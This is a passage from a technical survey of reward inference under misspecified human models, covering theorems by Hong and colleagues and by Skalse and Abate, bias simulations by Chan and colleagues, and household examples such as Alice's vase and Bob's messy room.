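Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, came to a more hopeful conclusion, although their first theorem is as pessimistic as any of these results. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true weights. They measure model error as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed action probabilities match the real ones and grows as they differ.

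The theorem applies when actions come from a continuous range. For any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations, some demonstrator behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every reward, yet has true reward weights far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the largest possible within the allowed range of weights.

In one example, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. This favours high numbers when $\theta$ is near 1 and low numbers when it is near 0. The observer sees a single choice, $a = 1$, and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact $\theta$ is near 0, but the person greatly overvalues numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that it barely affects their behaviour overall, so the observer's model of the person is almost right except about the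 one choice the observer saw.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the choices in the data. The person would also very rarely pick a number in that interval, so a larger sample would contain few such choices and lean towards low numbers.

### When small errors stay small

Their main result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action, a graph of the logarithm of its probability against the reward weights must curve downwards at a rate of at least $c$. The expected error then satisfies

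$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s, \theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s, \theta^*)\big)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true weights and behaviour, $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the inferred weights and assumed model, and the average on the right covers the states that the demonstrator visits.

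With unlimited data, the inferred weights are those that fit the behaviour best. Because the graph of the loss curves, weights at a distance $d$ from them fit worse by at least $cd^2/2$. The KL divergence is how much worse the true weights fit than a perfect description of the behaviour would. The inferred weights can't fit better than a perfect description, so $cd^2/2$ is at most the KL divergence when $d$ is the distance to the true weights. Halving the bound on this distance therefore requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

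Suppose a broken vase is worth −3 to Alice, and the model predicts that she goes round in 88% of crossings, but she actually does so in 83%. The divergence is about 0.011 and the observer infers −2.6, an error of 0.4. Here $c$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over all the weights the observer considers possible, where $p$ is the model's predicted chance of walking through. If these weights run from −3 to 0, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.46, which is close to the actual error. If they run from −5 to 0, the guarantee weakens to 1.1, because $p$ barely changes with the weight when walking through is very rare. When Alice hasn't noticed the direct path, the divergence is 1.3 and the bound is larger than the whole range of weights.

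Hong and colleagues consider the condition natural in many cases. It means roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make them choose vanilla. But they also give a counterexample, a 3 × 3 grid in which a near-optimal policy breaks the condition. As one reward parameter rises from 0 to 10, moving up is the best action at first, stops being the best between 4 and 6, and then becomes the best again.

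They also work out how much divergence particular biases can cause. Some people overestimate their control over chance, for instance, and so plan with the wrong dynamics. For a soft-optimal planner with such beliefs, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ is the largest error in the believed probabilities. A similar bound covers people who discount the future too heavily. These bounds shrink to zero with the bias, but they can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the probabilities allows a divergence of 10, almost a thousand times as large as in the vase example.

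Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the loss from using a reward inferred by an observer who watches a person in several environments and knows the features that the reward depends on. They assume that the person is slightly suboptimal and acts in every environment exactly as a soft-optimal agent with a slightly different reward would. The loss then has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is proportional to the person's own shortfall from the best achievable result, and no number of demonstrations removes it.

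A person whose choices are somewhat more or less random than the observer assumes meets this condition, because a different $\beta$ only rescales the reward. The Alice who never noticed the direct path doesn't meet it, because no reward close to her own explains how she would act in different rooms. In this room she acts as if the vase were precious, but in a room where the direct path is obvious she would act as if it were worthless.

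### Where the two groups disagree

Hong and colleagues prove that small mistakes about dynamics and discounting lead to limited errors in the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate prove that the same mistakes can lead to very large ones. Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions.

The most important difference is whether the data single out one reward. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the demonstrations best and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. Their theorems about discounting and dynamics depend on the ambiguity, since the carpet example works only if the observer can add 95 in one place and subtract 100 in another without affecting the fit. Hong and colleagues' bound therefore applies only if something else has already removed that freedom, in which case Skalse and Abate's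 examples no longer apply.

Skalse and Abate also disagree with Hong and colleagues about how to measure the error. Skalse and Abate reject the distance between weights because rewards with similar weights can have opposite rankings. Hong and colleagues chose that distance because an observer often doesn't know where a robot will use the reward, and in some environments even a slight difference in weights can lead to bad behaviour. The STARC distance, which Skalse and Abate use instead, doesn't solve the problem of unknown environments. Skalse and Abate say that none of the standard models can guarantee the right policies under different dynamics, even when the behavioural model is correct. A robot that has to weigh Alice's vase against its own task needs the weight itself, so Hong and colleagues' measure is more useful for this purpose, provided the features have a fixed meaning and scale.

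The remaining disagreement is over whether to judge a model by its worst case or its typical case. A model fails Skalse and Abate's definition if there is a single bad pair of rewards, though they acknowledge that such a model could still give good answers for most rewards. For example, an algorithm that favours small weights is unlikely to add thousands to one step and subtract them from the next. They suggest restricting the definition to a set of likely rewards. If the true reward is in this set with 95% probability, the algorithm also chooses from the set, and the model is robust within it, then the error is small with at least 95% probability. They do not establish which realistic sets would meet these conditions.

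Hong and colleagues' guarantee covers the average over datasets, but an observer may be unable to check its conditions. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it. Later authors sometimes omit their positive result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for instance, cites both groups as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle.

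The pessimistic theorems show that a nearly correct model does not in general guarantee a nearly correct reward. They do not establish how often the bad cases occur.

### From policies to observed states

These results all assume that the observer sees actions or knows the policy. An observer who sees only states is in no better position, and a lemma in Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper explains why.

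Let $h$ be any fixed process that turns a policy into data. For a film, $h$ gives the probability of each sequence of states, and for a photograph it gives the probability of each final state. The lemma says that if $f$ is not robust to misspecification with $g$, although $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, then $h \circ f$ is not robust to misspecification with $h \circ g$. (The notation $h \circ f$ means applying $f$ and then $h$.)

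Suppose two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are far apart but $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Applying $h$ to both sides gives $h(f(R_1)) = h(g(R_2))$. So if the true reward is $R_2$, the states will match what the observer expects from $R_1, even with unlimited photographs of the room. If $f$ can't separate two distant rewards even when the model is correct, applying $h$ can't separate them either. Skalse and Abate later extended the lemma to errors measured by a distance.

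The lemma extends the results about disturbed policies and wrong discount factors. It also covers the case where Alice has false beliefs about the dynamics, because her beliefs don't affect which states a given policy produces. It doesn't cover an observer who is wrong about the dynamics, because that observer also has the wrong $h$. The wrong $h$ is another source of error, like the one that led the observer of the dusty vase to mistake neglect for effort.

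The lemma holds in only one direction, so the reassuring results about policies may fail for states. In the earlier example, Alice cares about the vase but daydreams, and goes round it only 60% of the time. An observer who knew her policy would correctly infer that going round is better. After five crossings, however, the vase has only an 8% chance of being whole. An observer who sees just the final state will usually find the vase broken, which by the earlier calculation favours the hypothesis that Alice is indifferent to it by 2.1 to 1. Final states from many such rooms would correct the mistake, but RLSP uses only one.

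### Rewards with only a few features

RLSP fits weights on a few features of the state instead of searching through every possible reward, so some of the negative results may not apply to it.

The theorems about discounting and dynamics depend on pairs of rewards that differ by potential shaping or redistribution. Skalse and Abate note that the theorems may no longer hold if the observer can exclude such pairs in advance. In their example, the observer knows that only one transition is rewarded, so using the wrong discount factor doesn't change which policy is best.

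Defining the reward on features of the state often has a similar effect. The carpet example needs one reward for stepping onto the carpet and another for stepping off, but a state-only reward with a single carpet feature has only one weight, for being on it. The careless route needs a bonus of 10 when the vase survives. If the only feature is whether the vase is whole, the careful route earns the same bonus, so the adjustment now changes Alice's behaviour.

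Without this freedom, a wrong discount factor can produce a much more modest error. Suppose Alice reaches the door in two steps by walking through the vase and in four by going round, then stays there. She earns 1 for each step at the door and loses $v$ for each step that the vase lies broken. Her choices show that going round is worth 2 more to her, which gives

$$v = 2(1-\gamma) + \gamma^2 - \gamma^4.$$

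If her discount factor is 0.9, the true value of $v$ is 0.35. An observer who assumes 0.91 infers 0.32, and one who assumes 0.95 infers 0.19. The error in $v$ grows as the assumed discount factor gets further from the true one, but the observer never concludes that she likes broken vases.

Restricting the reward to a few weights can also help an observer who knows the policy detect a wrong model, because there may be no values of those weights that fit the policy well.

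This protection has limits. Nearly indifferent agents remain a problem, since weights of 0.01 and −0.01 on a single feature still produce almost the same behaviour. The features must also be able to express the true reward, and they can't if Alice goes round for the view and there is no feature for it. Even the right features don't help if Alice goes round because she never noticed the direct path. Her true reward, which has a weight of 0 on broken vases, is among the candidates, but the observer's behavioural model rules it out.

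## How far does accuracy fall in experiments and in realistic environments?

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how accurately an observer can infer the rewards of an ordinary person with ordinary biases. To measure that accuracy, researchers need demonstrators whose true rewards they know. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that real people's rewards are hard to learn, because an experimenter would have to make assumptions about their biases and the experiment wouldn't reveal whether those assumptions were wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases.

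### Biases built into a planner

A rational planner finds the value of each state by repeating the Bellman update until the values settle:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this update.

| Bias | Change to the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A soft maximum replaces the maximum | The person sometimes picks worse actions |
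| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale | With a large n, the person treats the likeliest outcome as certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Give extra probability to good outcomes, or to bad ones | The person takes too many risks, or too few |
| Prospect bias | Compress large gains and losses, and give losses their own weight | The person may fear losses more than they value gains |
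| Extremal bias | Replace the sum of present and future reward with something closer to the larger of the two | The person cares about the best moment and neglects how long it lasts |
| Myopia | Lower γ, or stop planning after h steps | The person ignores distant rewards |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discount steeply at first and gently later | The person overvalues what is immediate |

The experiments tested the biases in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states had rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps, including the actions, and computed the exact posterior. Any errors therefore came from the person's behaviour or the observer's model of it, not from the inference algorithm.

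The score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. An observer who ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely has a log loss of 4.16. When the person had one of the other biases and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$, the loss could be higher than 4.16, which is worse than ignoring the behaviour. Using the wrong model raised the loss much more than changing from one bias to another did under the right model. A simulated driving task gave the same result.

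### A short-sighted walker

In one of their examples, a person on a 5 × 5 grid of ice and holes can reach one reward at the top or another at the bottom. Each is worth between 0 and 4, and falling into a hole subtracts 10. The person plans at most four steps ahead, too few to take the top reward into account, and so walks to the bottom one. A Boltzmann-rational person would take this route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. The observer therefore infers that the two are close in value, or that the bottom one is larger.

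A simplified calculation, which ignores distances and slips, shows how confident this observer can become. Suppose the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1. The observer starts with 25 equally likely pairs of whole-number rewards, so the true pair has a probability of 4%. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational person with the true rewards would go to the bottom 4.7% of the time, compared with an average of 50% across all 25 pairs. Seeing the person walk to the bottom once therefore cuts the probability of the true pair to 0.4%. With $\beta = 10$, it falls below one in 100 trillion.

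An observer who knew about the four-step limit would rule out only the five pairs in which the bottom reward is worth nothing, and the probability of the true pair would rise to 5%.

The observer doesn't need to see any actions to make this mistake. Finding the person at the bottom reward is enough.

### Biases that reveal more

Short-sightedness can also help an observer who knows about it. Suppose the larger reward on the ice is worth 4, and the person now plans five steps ahead. The person goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1, and to the larger one if the smaller is worth nothing. A rational person takes the detour to the larger reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour whether the smaller one is worth anything.

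In the random environments, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which a correctly informed observer learned more from the biased person than from a rational one. Fairly strong optimism was the most informative. The noisy Alice in an earlier example was informative for a similar reason, since her slips showed how much she minded breaking the vase. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies the reward exactly, while a rational person's policy reveals nothing about it.

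The same effect appeared in the driving task, where a driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed. In one test, the observer chose among four candidate weights on speed. In another, a different algorithm estimated the reward weights directly.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (1.39 for guessing) | Similarity of estimated weights to true ones (1 = same direction) | Share of best return earned with the estimate |
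|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 98% |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 86% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever their weight on speed, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if their weight on speed was high enough. Return can also be a misleading measure of an inferred reward, as the last column shows. An estimate with a similarity of only 0.35 still achieved 86% of the best return because the test used the same merging task that the driver had demonstrated.

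In all these tests the observer knew the driver's planning horizon, but an inexact model can also be useful. In many of the random environments, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing the two forms of myopia, a low $\gamma$ and a hard limit on steps, also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

### Why another set of tests looks more hopeful

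Hong and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward improves steadily as the observer's model gets closer to the person's real behaviour. They began with three 8 × 4 gridworlds that contained lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1. Each step had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer knew how often the person took each action in each state, and chose the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move, and others discounted the future too steeply.

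In all three grids, small differences between the person's policy and the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the difference. The difference in policy predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, the same false belief about unintended moves distorted the inferred reward more than in the other two, but it also changed the person's behaviour more.

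A large bias can still cause large errors in the inferred reward in this kind of environment. Suppose the waypoint is 3 steps away and the goal is 12 steps away, and a person who stops at one of them receives its reward at every later step, 1 for the waypoint or 3 for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.98, the goal is worth $3 \times 0.98^9 \approx 2.5$ times as much as the waypoint. With a discount factor of 0.85, it is worth only $3 \times 0.85^9 \approx 0.7$ times as much, so a myopic person stops at the waypoint. An observer who assumes the person is optimal with a discount factor of 0.98 then concludes that the goal's reward is at most 1.2.

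The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 recorded states and actions. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines. The researchers stopped training others early to imitate pilots who were still learning. The results matched those from the gridworlds.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing a simplified version and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching a pad off to one side. The researchers started with a model that assumed a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in more of the human policy. As they did, the error in the pad's inferred position fell, and a small error in the model never led to a badly wrong inferred reward.

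These results look better than those of Chan and colleagues for several reasons. Each test had only one unknown number, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data were enough to identify it. Their observers also had either the full policy or thousands of observations. Most importantly, they measured how much an observer gains by improving the model, while Chan and colleagues measured how much an observer loses by keeping the standard one. In the test with human players, the error was largest for the observer who assumed near-optimal behaviour, and an observer who sees only states has to start from that assumption. Reducing the error required recordings of the players' actions.

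An observer who finds only the wreck of a lander would be in a much worse position. If they assume the pilot was near-optimal, they would naturally infer that the pilot was aiming for the spot where the wreck lies.

People also change as they practise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which infers the reward of someone who is still learning, notes that several earlier models of human mistakes assume a fixed policy. For example, someone who now cooks well might still have a kitchen full of pans they burnt while learning.

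### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that believes the shopper also considered a larger, cheaper bag will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

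Freedman and colleagues simulated people who picked the best path through four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava from a limited set of options, called the choice set. The observer assumed a different choice set. The researchers measured regret, the amount of true reward a robot loses compared with one that inferred its reward from the correct set. They ran 24 tests for each kind of mistake about the choice set.

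| The observer's assumed set | Does the person's real set include the best path? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Suppose a person has two bad routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less. If the observer doesn't know about the worse route and believes the person turned down several good ones, the chosen route looks like the worst available, and the observer concludes that the person likes lava.

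Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero if the observer is as likely to assume too many options as too few, and the person would choose the same path from either set of options. This result is reassuring only if real mistakes are that balanced. An observer who assumes that people notice everything will keep making the kind of mistake in the fourth row, which is harmful on average. For example, such an observer would make this mistake about the Alice who had never noticed the direct path past the vase.

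In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person had a more natural limitation. They considered only paths that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a place to stop. A path that avoided both the lava and the goal would have been better. The observer assumed that the person had considered and rejected this path, which led to a regret of 0.67.

These tests all used complete paths, but the same framework also applies to a single observed state. The choice set is then every state the person could have reached in $T$ steps, so an observer who assumes the wrong $T$ will have the wrong choice set.

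### Facts missing from the record

Behaviour can also look irrational because the observer knows less than the demonstrator did. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is the better treatment and that doctors err with one patient in four. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the inferred reward for B would exceed that for A by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ for every patient. A system that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

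Benac and colleagues simulated a traveller who turns left or right at a junction depending on a fact hidden from the observer. Ordinary IRL predicted almost every action correctly away from the junction, but its accuracy fell to 68% at the junction. In a simulated cancer treatment, the observer's accuracy was 94% when one minor measurement was missing and 88% when only the date was available.

Another experiment used real records of how intensive-care doctors treated patients with low blood pressure. Ordinary IRL predicted 63% of the doctors' decisions when given all 14 recorded clinical variables and the time, and 55% when given only the time.

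Benac and colleagues' own method keeps one reward for all patients but adds a correction for each patient's stay, making the corrections as small as possible while still explaining the decisions. The corrections raised accuracy to about 90% whichever variables the observer had, and were less than half as large when the observer had all of them. The correction for one stay can contain up to 120 numbers, which the method fits to the same decisions it is trying to explain, so the higher accuracy does not mean that it found the missing facts. Benac and colleagues also assume that the doctors acted near-optimally. They acknowledge that someone who trusted the records more than the doctors could prefer the explanation that the doctors made mistakes.

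An observer with many records can at least notice when doctors give different treatments to patients who look the same, but an observer with a single state has no second case to compare.

Sometimes the demonstrator lacks information. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who doesn't notice ice on the road and passes dangerously close to parked cars. An observer who assumes the driver saw the ice has to attribute the risk to a preference, such as not minding a crash much. Their method takes the reward as known and infers what the driver ignores. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated a tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars, because parked cars matter so much to a safe route that drivers usually attended to them despite the bias. Banerjee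 and colleagues also applied the method to road scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless-car company, but those drivers were simulated too.

### Tests with people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used two road games, one in which 52 people crossed a street and another in which 47 people overtook cars on a highway. Standard adversarial IRL assumes that players plan to the end of the game. The new method combines several planners that share one reward but plan different numbers of steps ahead, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10, and learns which to rely on in each situation.

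On unseen games, modelling limited foresight raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% in the crossing game and from 63% to 72% on the highway. But the two methods inferred fairly similar rewards, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86. Rewards from two training runs of the new method correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the behavioural model altered the reward only slightly more than repeating the training did.

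This suggests that a wrong model of foresight can make predictions worse without changing the reward much. The evidence is limited, though, because two similar rewards can share the same errors and nobody knows what the players wanted. Copying the players' actions directly predicted better than either method, at 69% and 79%.

Studies of tidying come closer to observing only states. *My House, My Rules* (2021) learned how 75 people like to arrange objects from their finished arrangements, and predicted where each person would put things. These people were tidying on purpose, so it was reasonable to assume that the final state matched their wishes.

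In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025), people arranged objects in simulated kitchens and living rooms and rated their satisfaction with the result from 0 to 100. In some tasks they also rated an existing arrangement before changing it. An observer of ordinary rooms would need ratings like these as an independent measure of how far a room is from what someone wants.

### What researchers have measured from states alone

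Most of the evidence about biased behaviour comes from observers who could see actions.

| Work | What the observer saw | Who behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | States and actions | Simulated people with biases |
| Hong and colleagues | States and actions | Simulated people with biases, and 10 real players |
| Freedman and colleagues | Complete paths | Simulated people with limited options |
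| Benac and colleagues | Actions and part of each state | Simulated experts and real doctors |
| Kim and colleagues | States and actions | 99 real players |
| Shah and colleagues | One state | A simulated Alice whose room suited her |
| Lindner and Shah | 1 to 50 states | Simulated experts |
| *My House, My Rules* | Finished arrangements | 75 people tidying on purpose |

None of the three state-only studies measured what happens when the demonstrator falls well short of their own aims. The other five studies provide only suggestive evidence about an observer who sees states. Their negative results are more likely to apply to that observer than their positive ones, because someone who can infer the right reward from 10,000 actions may be unable to do so from one photograph.

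Even with near-optimal demonstrators, accuracy from states alone varies a great deal. In the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, Deep RLSP behaved correctly in every room that RLSP had solved, provided it used the hand-written features. It did less well on the one-legged hopper. The near-expert score reported earlier came from the version where a fall only incurs a penalty. In the version where a fall ends the run, Deep RLSP scored 47 against the expert's 3,274, again from ten observed states. The robot had learned to hop but tended to fall forwards, so its score depended heavily on how each version treated falls.

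### Bob's messy room

Real homes add problems that none of these simulated environments contained. In Lindner and Shah's example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An observer who sees the mess can't easily tell how clean he wants the room to be.

Suppose a tidy room is worth 2 to Bob and tidying normally costs him 1, but a deadline this week raises the cost to 5 an evening. He leaves clothes on the floor for five evenings in a row. An observer who assumes the normal cost of 1 compares two hypotheses, that a tidy room is worth 2 to Bob and that it is worth nothing. Bob's behaviour is 148 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. With the true cost of 5, it is only 1.2 times as likely, because almost anyone that busy would leave the clothes there.

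Bob is using his time rationally, but the observer is mistaken about his circumstances. The observer could correct this mistake by learning about the deadline, but nothing in the room indicates that there is one.

### Several people in one house

Most homes reflect the decisions of more than one person. RLSP and Deep RLSP both model the state as the result of one person's actions, and Lindner and Shah warn that this ignores the constraints people impose on each other.

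Suppose Alice likes the living room at 22°C and her flatmate likes it at 18°C. Each adjusts the thermostat when passing, and the robot finds it at 20°C. If the robot models them as one person, it infers a preference for 20°C, which neither of them has. If they disagree about a window instead, and the robot finds it open on half the days, the best fit is a person who doesn't care whether it's open, although Alice and her flatmate both care a lot.

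Constraints can mislead an observer even when people's preferences don't conflict. A parent may keep a vase on a high shelf, where nobody can enjoy it, because a toddler would break it anywhere else. A robot that attributes the vase's position to one person's taste will infer that the person likes vases on high shelves, and may keep it there after the child has grown up.

Having several residents can also help an observer separate lasting preferences from one person's task, but the observer then needs to model several people and have some idea of which preferences they share.

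### Unfinished plans

RLSP assumes that Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives. This assumption comes from maximum-causal-entropy IRL, where it is more reasonable because a recorded demonstration has an end. In a home, Alice is usually partway through a task when the robot arrives.

In the earlier example of a robot that starts work the day before Alice moves house, a wrong assumption about when her plan ends can reverse the sign of an inferred weight. Suppose she dislikes having boxes in the hall, and each one lowers her reward by 0.5. Packing a box lowers it by another 1, but she packs 20 because the move is worth far more to her than that. If an observer believes that her plan ends today, packing makes sense only if each box is worth more than 1 to her. The observer therefore infers a positive weight for boxes, although the true weight is −0.5.

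This mistake might be useful for one day, since the robot would help her pack, but after the move it would start packing up the new house.

A longer horizon doesn't solve this problem, because it only extends the past. The snapshot method of Chandra and colleagues does sum over possible futures, but the observer has to supply a list of goals, and the method can't find moving house if it isn't on the list.

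### Conditions that nobody arranged

Some of the things people care about most, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere, are not the result of human action. The air is breathable whether or not Alice values breathing, so observing that it is breathable leaves the odds that she values breathing at 1 to 1.

The observer can also get the sign of a reward wrong. For example, human activity has raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. An observer who assumes that people act near-optimally, with full knowledge of the consequences, may infer that they wanted the increase.

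RLSP can detect how people have changed their surroundings to suit themselves, but not how evolution has adapted people to their surroundings. Shah and colleagues consider this limitation a minor problem for household robots, but think it may become important for more capable AI systems.

For a household example, suppose Alice enjoys the afternoon sun in her kitchen but has never had to do anything to get it. A robot that has learned her reward from the state of the kitchen would have no reason to avoid stacking crates in front of the window.

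### Small errors in the observer's own model

Shah expects even slight errors in RLSP's model of the environment, whether in the dynamics, the features or the set of available actions, to cause large errors in the inferred reward.

The dusty vase example showed the effect of a wrong belief about dynamics. A robot with no knowledge of dynamics could only look for patterns and preserve them. For example, it might notice that most cliffs have no warning signs and stop people from putting one up.

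As an example of an error in the features, suppose Alice walks around a vase of flowers, and the observer has a feature for spilled flowers but none for broken vases. The observer will infer a negative weight on spilled flowers. A robot that uses this weight will avoid breaking the vase while it holds flowers, but may break it once it is empty.

An error in the set of actions has the same effect as a wrong choice set. In the original example, Alice could walk through the vase or take a detour that lowered her reward by 1. Suppose she could also step over it without lowering her reward, and the observer doesn't know this. After five crossings, the intact vase favours a weight of −3 over a weight of 0 by only 13 to 1, because someone indifferent to the vase would often step over it. The observer still calculates odds of 377 to 1 because they believe every crossing required a detour.

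Shah compares RLSP with a project that would record many people for months and apply ordinary IRL to the recordings. He guesses the project would be less fragile and work better, mainly because it would have far more data. But he expects both approaches to give bad results if a robot simply maximised the inferred reward.

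## Can a reward be learned from behaviour that was not near-optimal?

An observer who doesn't assume that behaviour was near-optimal can't rule out any reward without other knowledge to replace that assumption. This could be knowledge of how the demonstrator behaves in tasks with known rewards, how far they fell short of optimal behaviour, which of their attempts were better, or why they made a particular change. Some methods also need recorded actions.

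### Learning how a person goes wrong

If Alice looks at her phone and walks into the vase in 80% of crossings, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that a broken vase is worth +0.4 to her. Suppose the observer has also watched her pass a jug in another room, and knows that a broken jug is worth −3 to her. The Boltzmann model predicts that she will hit the jug 12% of the time, but she also hits it 80% of the time. Her phone has therefore raised the log-odds of a collision by about 3.4. Subtracting the same 3.4 from the log-odds for the vase gives a value of −3 instead of +0.4.

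Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn such corrections without assuming what form the bias takes. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A Boltzmann observer can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

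Their method learns the person's behavioural model along with the reward. It assumes that people plan in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because a person who always acts against the opposite reward would behave identically. The observer therefore also needs one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.
- The person is close to optimal, though possibly with systematic mistakes.

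The behavioural model is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated updates of a rational planner but have adjustable weights. Gradient descent can fit either the network or the rewards to the person's behaviour while the other is held fixed. If the rewards are known for 7,000 tasks, the algorithm trains the network on those tasks and then infers the rewards of 1,000 others. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the person's policies.

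The tests used 14 × 14 gridworlds and 12 simulated people. Six were free of noise: an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, and two who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows what share of the best possible reward a robot earned when it planned with the inferred reward.

| How the observer modelled the person | Six noise-free people | Six noisy people | All twelve |
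|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact near-optimal planner, no network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a network loses much more than this gains. Their conclusion fits the results for noise-free people, where the exact planner did best even when the people were biased, but not those for noisy people, where it did much worse than either learned network.

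The version without known rewards still depends heavily on near-optimal behaviour. Its score fell to about 3% when it didn't start from a network that imitated optimal agents.

The method also needs actions, because it fits the network to the person's action probabilities. It can only correct mistakes that carry over from one task to another, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. If Alice goes round the vase because she has never noticed the direct path, the method can't learn this from her behaviour in other rooms.

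### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, rather than learning how rewards lead to behaviour and then working backwards. The training data cover many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network compresses the behaviour into a list of numbers, and another uses that list to predict the reward of any state. The behaviour can consist of observations alone, without recorded actions.

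With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average reward among everyone who behaves in that way. Suppose that in the training homes where the vase survived five crossings, the reward for a broken vase is −3 for 30% of the owners and 0 for the rest, many of whom never noticed the direct path. The network will predict −0.9, whereas the observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality was 99.7% confident that the reward was −3.

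The main tests used a simulated robot arm. In the hardest task, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal without touching the object. The score was 1 minus the object's average distance from the goal, measured as a fraction of its initial distance. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or slightly below.

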